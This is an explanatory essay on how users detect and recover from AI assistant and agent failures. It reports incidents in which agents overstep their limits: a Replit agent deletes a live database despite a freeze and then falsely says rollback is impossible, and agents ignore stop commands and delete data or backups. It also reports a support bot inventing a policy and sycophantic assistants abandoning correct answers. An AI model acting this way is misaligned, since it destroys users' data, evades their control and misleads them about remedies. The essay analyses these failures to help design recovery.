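Admitting a silent failure can also make an assistant less popular. In *To Err is AI*, Do, Kong and colleagues tested a chatbot meant to nudge quiet members of a group discussion. In one condition, it never identified anyone as quiet. Participants rated their acceptance of this chatbot at 4.96 on average, but at 4.33 if it let them dispute its assessment and then apologised and corrected itself. The gap is modest, since individual ratings typically varied by almost two points. Still, a company that looks only at ratings would have a reason not to correct such errors.

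*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) found that people often stopped using a voice assistant for the task it had failed at, then later went back to using it much as before.

### How users of Claude respond to trouble

The largest study of repair is part of Shao and colleagues' analysis of Claude.ai conversations. They used a language model to look for friction, meaning any event that slows or blocks a user's progress, and found it in 49.7 percent of conversations. Claude was the sole source in 38.6 percent of these cases and the user in 19.4 percent, usually because the request was too vague. Both contributed in the remaining 42 percent, typically when a vague request led Claude to misread what the user wanted.

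Users made an active attempt to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. About half of the conversations with friction contained a direct repair, such as a correction or a missing piece of information, and in 22.3 percent the user tried the request again in another form. Fewer than one in a hundred restarted within the same chat. (The data don't capture users who closed the chat and opened a new one.)

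A model also judged whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, learning or a better result.

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asked questions to clear up an ambiguity (all kinds) | 67.1% |
| Made a repair (all kinds) | 61.8% |

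Rewording did worse, ending unproductively in 19.8 percent of cases when the user changed only the language and in 40.4 percent when the user removed an image and tried again.

People choose a strategy to suit the problem, so the table doesn't show that users should challenge Claude more. Someone who removes an image has probably run into something Claude can't process, which no rewording will fix. Someone who challenges a line of reasoning has found a specific flaw, which another reply can often fix, and probably knows more about the subject. The people who reworded their requests might have done no better by challenging Claude instead.

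The measure of success also favours challenges. A user can correct a factual error only if she already knows or has found the right fact. When Claude agrees with her, the exchange looks productive, although she may have gained only an apology. A model judged these outcomes from the conversation alone, so its ratings do not show whether the corrected answers worked in use.

The 78.7 percent figure describes only what people do after a problem becomes apparent, so it also can't measure how well they recover from silent failures. If Claude confidently gives a false refund rule and the user thanks it, the transcript contains no friction unless the annotating model happens to recognise the rule as false.

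### When the challenge is wrong

A user who tries to correct an assistant can cause a new silent failure, because assistants tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. If the assistant correctly says that a fare is non-refundable and the traveller replies, "That can't be right," it may apologise and tell her that she can get her money back. She has helped to cause this error and is especially unlikely to question it.

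Shao and colleagues' figures can't rule this out. Their list of active recovery strategies includes using urgency, emotional stakes or claims of authority to get past a refusal. If Claude complied when it should have kept refusing, a model reading the transcript might well have labelled the outcome productive.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a real office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock, and it set prices to zero and bought a live fish before the business went broke. This is indirect evidence about refund rules, because the customers wanted free goods and were not disputing facts. But ordinary conversation was enough to move the agent away from a goal it had been pursuing correctly.

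Whether a challenge helps depends on how well the user chooses which answers to challenge. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant gets 90 out of 100 answers right. When challenged, it corrects 60 percent of its wrong answers and abandons 10 percent of its right ones.

| What she challenges | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
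| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Every answer | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 15 doubtful answers, of which 5 are wrong | 3 | 1 | 92 |

Asking "Are you sure?" after every reply leaves the user worse off. The assistant is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it gives so many more right answers that the question spoils more answers than it fixes. She would do better to supply evidence ("The railway's page says refunds end at midnight on Wednesday") or to have the assistant open that page and show her the passage.

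### Stopping an agent

Once an agent is acting, a correction has to reach it in time and be effective. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 public incidents in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people who used or encountered it. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, "agentic" tag and title words, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 950 against the original news reports.

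The researchers also checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all, so the 695 are probably about three quarters of the eligible records.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also coded the system's autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent worked by itself between exchanges with a person. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens after an error.

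| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not undo the harm or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

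All 42 incidents are in the collection because an attempt to regain control failed, and the 17 in the third row are those that involved a highly autonomous agent. This means that 17 out of 42 is not the share of stop commands that agents ignored. People don't file incident reports when an agent stops as instructed, so the collection can't show how often stopping succeeds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts, and they note that public records probably over-represent severe cases.

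The collection is more useful for showing how stopping fails. In the low-autonomy cases, the system most often carried on after the user objected, though the user could still close the window. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had explicitly rejected them.

A highly autonomous agent can finish before anyone reacts. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. Even a user watching the screen would have had to understand what was happening and reach the right control in that time.

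In another case, the user noticed the problem quickly, but nearly all of the damage happened while she was trying to stop the agent. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete the messages in her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

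Wang and colleagues point out that users who regained control usually did so from outside the chat. When one man's Alexa speaker started playing music at 2 a.m. while he was away, he could not stop it from his phone, and the police eventually went in and unplugged it. A typed "stop" is another message for the model to interpret, so a dependable stop control has to work independently of the model, by cutting off its access to tools.

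Even that control doesn't recall what the agent has already set in motion, such as the technicians an Australian telecoms company's software kept sending out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. It can also interrupt a task at a bad moment. If a traveller stops the assistant during a ticket exchange, after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, she has no ticket. After a stop, the system should therefore list what the agent has finished and what it has left half done.

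### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was "vibe coding", which means describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the software. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives SaaStr's account.

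Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. Wang and colleagues use this case to argue that a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others, not a physical barrier.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, the day after he reported the deletion: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

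He could see the deletion once he looked for the data. The false statement about recovery was a second, silent failure. It could have made the loss permanent, because a user who believes she can't undo the harm will not try. SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

Lemkin had a way to check the agent's claim, because Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reversed database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. Either way, an agent that has just caused a failure is a poor source on whether it can be reversed,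 and the provider's documentation or support staff are better sources.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, it similarly reported that it could not restore the person's place, though in this case that may well have been true. Users cannot tell from the wording of such a message whether the limit is real or invented.

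Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund and, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, said the company had backups. Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to SaaStr, Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding an instruction or describing its options correctly.

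### How far back an undo reaches

Users can easily misjudge how much an undo feature restores. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and even then restores only the development database. Someone who rolls back an app after an agent has damaged live data could see the old version return and assume that the data had been restored too.

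Restoring data also has a time limit. Replit's *Data recovery* lists 7 days of history for live databases on one plan and 28 days on the more expensive ones. That would be ample for a deleted database, which somebody will miss within hours, but it might not be enough when an agent quietly enters wrong values. Some of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant lasted up to 60 days, and a user who discovered an error that old would find it in every available copy.

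Going back also loses more good data as the delay grows. If a business restores a database to its state three weeks ago, it removes three weeks of genuine orders along with the errors. When a customer restores a scheduled backup, Replit keeps the replaced data, but the customer needs the support team to get it back. Reversing only the bad change would avoid this loss, but it requires a record of exactly what the agent changed.

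Some actions can't be undone because of how the agent carried them out. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, from which the files could have been restored, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Designers can often prevent this by giving an agent only the reversible version of a command.

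### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A failure is harder to undo when a person has already acted on the system's bad advice. Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), heard by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and then claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

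Moffatt had no reason to notice anything wrong until he applied for the money and the airline refused. By then he had taken the flights, so he could no longer choose cheaper flights or stay at home, and compensation was the only remedy left.

The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued in its defence that the customer could have found the right information there. This argument assumes that users will catch a chatbot's errors. The tribunal rejected it, seeing no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

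Moffatt had kept a screenshot of his conversation with the chatbot. Without it, he would have had to prove what the chatbot had told him months earlier, and only the airline would have had a record. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading, but the airline still did not pay what he asked for, so he needed a tribunal to decide. It ruled more than a year after his flights.

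The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and few people will go to a tribunal over a £20 train ticket. It shows what recovery can require, but is weaker evidence of what customers can normally expect.

### Preparing for recovery before the failure

Lemkin could recover because a copy of the data existed, and Moffatt because he had a record and a tribunal to take it to. All of these were in place before either man knew he needed them. An assistant can make similar preparations for ordinary tasks, and the right preparation depends on the action.

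| What the assistant does | Preparation | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a trip to the calendar | Keep the earlier version | Almost nothing |
| Deletes old files | Move them to a bin for a month | Storage, and some private files may need to go at once |
| Emails colleagues | Hold the message for ten minutes | A delay, and no help after sending |
| Buys a ticket | Reserve first, or choose a refundable fare | The seat may go, or the fare may be higher |
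| Gives advice on refunds | Save the answer with its source | The user must still find out that it was wrong |

Delaying an action is the only one of these methods that prevents the harm altogether, which makes it attractive for messages and payments that can't be recalled. But a ten-minute hold helps only users who look again within ten minutes. Most people who send a wrong email probably don't, unless the assistant shows them the text during the hold. A delay could also do more harm than the error it guards against, for example when a traveller needs the last seat on a train.

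Whether it is worth paying extra for a reversible booking depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a refundable ticket costs £3 more than a £40 ticket that allows no changes. If the assistant books the wrong ticket 2 percent of the time and the traveller notices half of these errors before the deadline, the refundable fare saves her an average of 40p per booking (0.02 × 0.5 × £40). This is less than the extra £3, so she would do better to buy the cheaper ticket and spend a few seconds checking the date before she approves the payment. The refundable fare would be worth buying if the error rate were above 15 percent, but she might then prefer to book the ticket herself.

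Keeping records takes the least effort, but users seldom think to do it when an answer seems fine. A product could do it for them by emailing a record of each purchase, with the original request and the assistant's reply. The record should be stored where the agent can't alter it. PocketOS had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the database because one access token covered both.

The remaining option is to hand the problem to a person. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants wanted this mainly after the chatbot's own repair had failed. A designer could follow that order by having the assistant attempt one repair, then giving the user a clear route to a person. That person needs the record of what happened and the authority to refund, restore or cancel.

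Taking a fault to a company's support staff is sensible, but users also need to know that a person is answering. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which customers of Cursor asked its support service about a login bug and received replies from "Sam", who said that company policy allowed only one device. Sam was an AI agent, and the policy did not exist. Customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

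Some people harmed by an agent have none of these options. The member who lost a place on the waiting list had no chat in which to correct the agent, no way to stop it and no record of the request that caused the loss. Only the business that ran the list could have told the member what had happened, provided it had noticed the problem itself.
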